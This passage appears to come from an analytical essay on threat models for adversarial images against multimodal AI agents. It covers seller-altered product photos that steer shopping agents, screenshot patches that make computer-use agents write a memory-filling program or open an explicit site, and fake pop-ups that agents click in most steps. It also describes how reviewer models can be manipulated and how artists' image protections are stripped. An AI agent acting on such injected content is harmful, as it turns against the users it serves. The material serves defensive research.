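Without that captioner, the attacker had to optimise against open CLIP models and hope the image would transfer. This worked in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o captioned the pictures itself, and in 10% when it saw only the screenshot. The picture's small area was part of the difficulty, since success in a simplified test rose from 29% to 55% when its relative size went from 128/2048 to 256/512. Success was lower at every size when the page also had text describing the original picture.

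Plain text worked better on GPT-4o than any of these image attacks. When Wu and colleagues let the seller add instructions to the product description, the attack succeeded in 40% of tasks. They still recommend more work on images, because an altered photograph is harder to detect and easier to deny. That argument depends on someone checking the listings, because otherwise the seller has no reason to alter the image instead of adding text.

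People who check a seller's photograph can't compare it with an original, because the seller supplied it. The picture needs to look like an ordinary product photograph and show the right product. A budget of 16/256 is a convenient way to ensure this in a test, but it rules out many pictures that shoppers would accept.

The goals about false product details bring back the problem of swapped pictures. If the seller wants the agent to think a red bag is blue, he could upload a photograph of a blue bag. The agent would be wrong about the bag even though it read the picture correctly. This is ordinary fraud and would fool a human shopper too, so a test of the model has to keep the true colour visible.

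A second model that reviews the agent's work doesn't necessarily limit the attacker. Wu and colleagues added a reviewer that could reject a completed task and make the agent try again. When the reviewer received an unaltered caption, it reduced the attack's success from 31% to 25%. When the reviewer also received the attacker's caption, success rose to 36%, because the reviewer rejected some correct work and pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal.

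### A patch in a screenshot

Aichberger and colleagues had to keep their changes inside the patch, use whole-number pixel values and make sure the changes survived the resizing of the screenshot. The changes also could not affect a separate program that marks the buttons and text on the screen. The target output was a short program that would fill the computer's memory or open a pornographic website, and a single wrong token counted as failure.

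When a model samples its tokens, an attack with a long target has to make every token nearly certain, because the probabilities multiply. Aichberger and colleagues stopped the search only when every token of the program had a probability above 99%. At that threshold, the probability of the whole program could still be as low as 72% for 33 tokens (0.99^33) and 59% for 52. But when the agent always picked the most likely token, it wrote the program every time on the screen used for the attack.

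A patch optimised for one request and one screenshot worked on some new requests but never on a new screenshot. Optimising each patch on 12 requests and 12 screenshots took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. These patches worked on new requests and screenshots every time if the agent picked the most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time if it sampled. The attacker didn't need to control a larger area in these tests to make the patches work on more inputs.

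The attack still depended on knowing the model. One patch optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked on all three but failed on a fourth. Schaeffer and colleagues found similar failures to transfer.

The patch has to be inconspicuous because it spreads only if a user likes a wallpaper enough to install it, or a post looks normal enough for people to share. These people see the picture before any agent does, so the limit applies even if nobody watches the agent. Like the seller, they have never seen the original, and an odd texture in abstract wallpaper might not bother them.

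Aichberger and colleagues suggest a checker that reads only the user's request and the agent's next action, without the screenshot. Wu and colleagues' results support this idea, because their reviewer helped when the attacker couldn't reach it. Such a checker could catch a strange program but would probably miss a purchase of the wrong bag, since the user asked for a purchase.

### Pop-ups that anyone can see

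Zhang and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether people can see an attack if an agent works with little or no supervision. Their pop-ups contained a few words related to the user's request, an instruction to click and a false "OK" button. An experienced person would usually ignore them, but five commercial models from 2024 clicked on them in 80% to 100% of the steps in OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, and 62% to 78% in VisualWebArena, a test of web tasks.

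This attack uses written instructions, so it is weak evidence about optimised pixels. It does show that an attacker with a limited area and no limit on appearance can succeed without gradients or thousands of steps, and that the same pop-up design works on models from different companies.

The attacker had other advantages, though. By default, he knew what the user had asked for. When another model had to guess the request from the screen, the share of clicks fell from 93% to 54% for agents that used only screenshots on desktop tasks, and from 62% to 8% on web tasks. The attacker also gave the pop-up's coordinates. When he wrote "here" instead, the screenshot agents clicked on the pop-up in only 11% of steps, because they had trouble locating it.

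A website or advertising network may also set rules that limit an image's content rather than its distance from a starting picture. For example, an honest advertiser might have to label its ads. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the "OK" button with the word "ADVERTISEMENT", the same screenshot agents still clicked in 67% of steps. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups didn't help much either.

An attacker who can put a pop-up on the page has no pixel budget if the agent works alone. If a user is watching, a visible pop-up gives the user a chance to step in, so the attacker may prefer a hidden patch. Testers should state whether they assume that someone is watching, because the same agent may need a different limit in an office than on an unattended server.

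### Artists who alter their own pictures

Some artists and photographers protect their pictures by making adversarial changes to the pixels before publishing. These changes make it harder for an image generator to edit the picture or copy its style. PhotoGuard mainly targets editing, Glaze targets the copying of an artist's style, and Mist targets both. Technically, the artist is the attacker, because the altered image is meant to make someone else's model fail.

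The artist needs a budget because people have to enjoy looking at the result. Without one, he could prevent copying by publishing a plain grey square, but nobody would buy it. PhotoGuard and Mist limit the L-infinity norm of the change. Glaze limits a measure of perceptual difference, which is closer to what the artist cares about, because a change that is invisible in a busy oil painting may stand out in a flat cartoon even when the L-infinity norm is the same.

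The copier can try to remove the protection by adding noise to the published picture, compressing it, enlarging it or rebuilding it with another generator. He has no distance limit and only has to keep the style or subject he wants. The artist has to choose the protection before publishing, while the copier can try one method after another, look at the results and wait for better tools. The artist can't add newer protection to copies that have already spread.

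Artists' protections have done poorly in tests of removal. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig and colleagues found that simple, widely available methods, such as enlarging the image, were enough to bypass the protections they tested, including Glaze and Mist. *LightShed* (2025) describes a model trained to detect and remove protective changes.

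Work on vision-language models gives a possible reason. Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked pictures before passing them to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. The model's scores for captions and answers rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, while its scores on clean pictures hardly changed. The noise moved the encoder's output for an attacked picture back towards its output for the clean one. Noise can disrupt the exact pattern that an adversarial change depends on while leaving the subject of the photograph recognisable.

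Adding noise worked even when the attacker had prepared for it by averaging over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues caution that the defence doesn't hold up against an attacker who can adapt fully to it. That would be a serious weakness in a defence for a company's model, but it helps the artist less, because he can't adapt to a cleaning step the copier chooses later. Image generators also differ from captioning models, so these results are only indirect evidence about Glaze or Mist.

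Cleaning doesn't always work the first time, as the DiffPure results on jailbreak images showed, but a copier who got a poor result could try a higher noise level. Protection may still put off someone who copies thousands of pictures without checking them, and an artist may find that worth a little visible grain. To test whether protection stops a determined copier, a tester has to limit how much it changes the published picture but set no limit on the cleaning.

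The table lists the limits that follow for each kind of attacker, with the jailbreak for comparison.

| Case | Who supplies the image | Who sees it | Does success depend on its original content? | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of one's own session | The user | The user, and perhaps the company's filter | No | Valid pixel values, and the filter if there is one |
| False caption or answer | A third party | Usually the user | Yes | A small budget, or fresh captions from people |
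| Chosen message in a caption | A third party | Usually the user | No | The picture must look ordinary to the user |
| Product photograph for a shopping agent | The seller | Shoppers and the website's staff | Only if the goal is a false belief about the product | One region of the page, and an ordinary photograph of the right product |
| Patch in a wallpaper or post | A third party | People who install or share it | No | One region of the screen, and an ordinary appearance |
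| Pop-up for an unattended agent | An advertiser or intruder | Possibly nobody | No | One region of the screen, and any advertising rules |
| Protected artwork | The artist | The artist's audience | Yes | A budget small enough to keep the picture presentable |
| Cleaned copy of the artwork | The copier | The copier | Yes | No set distance, but the style or subject must survive |
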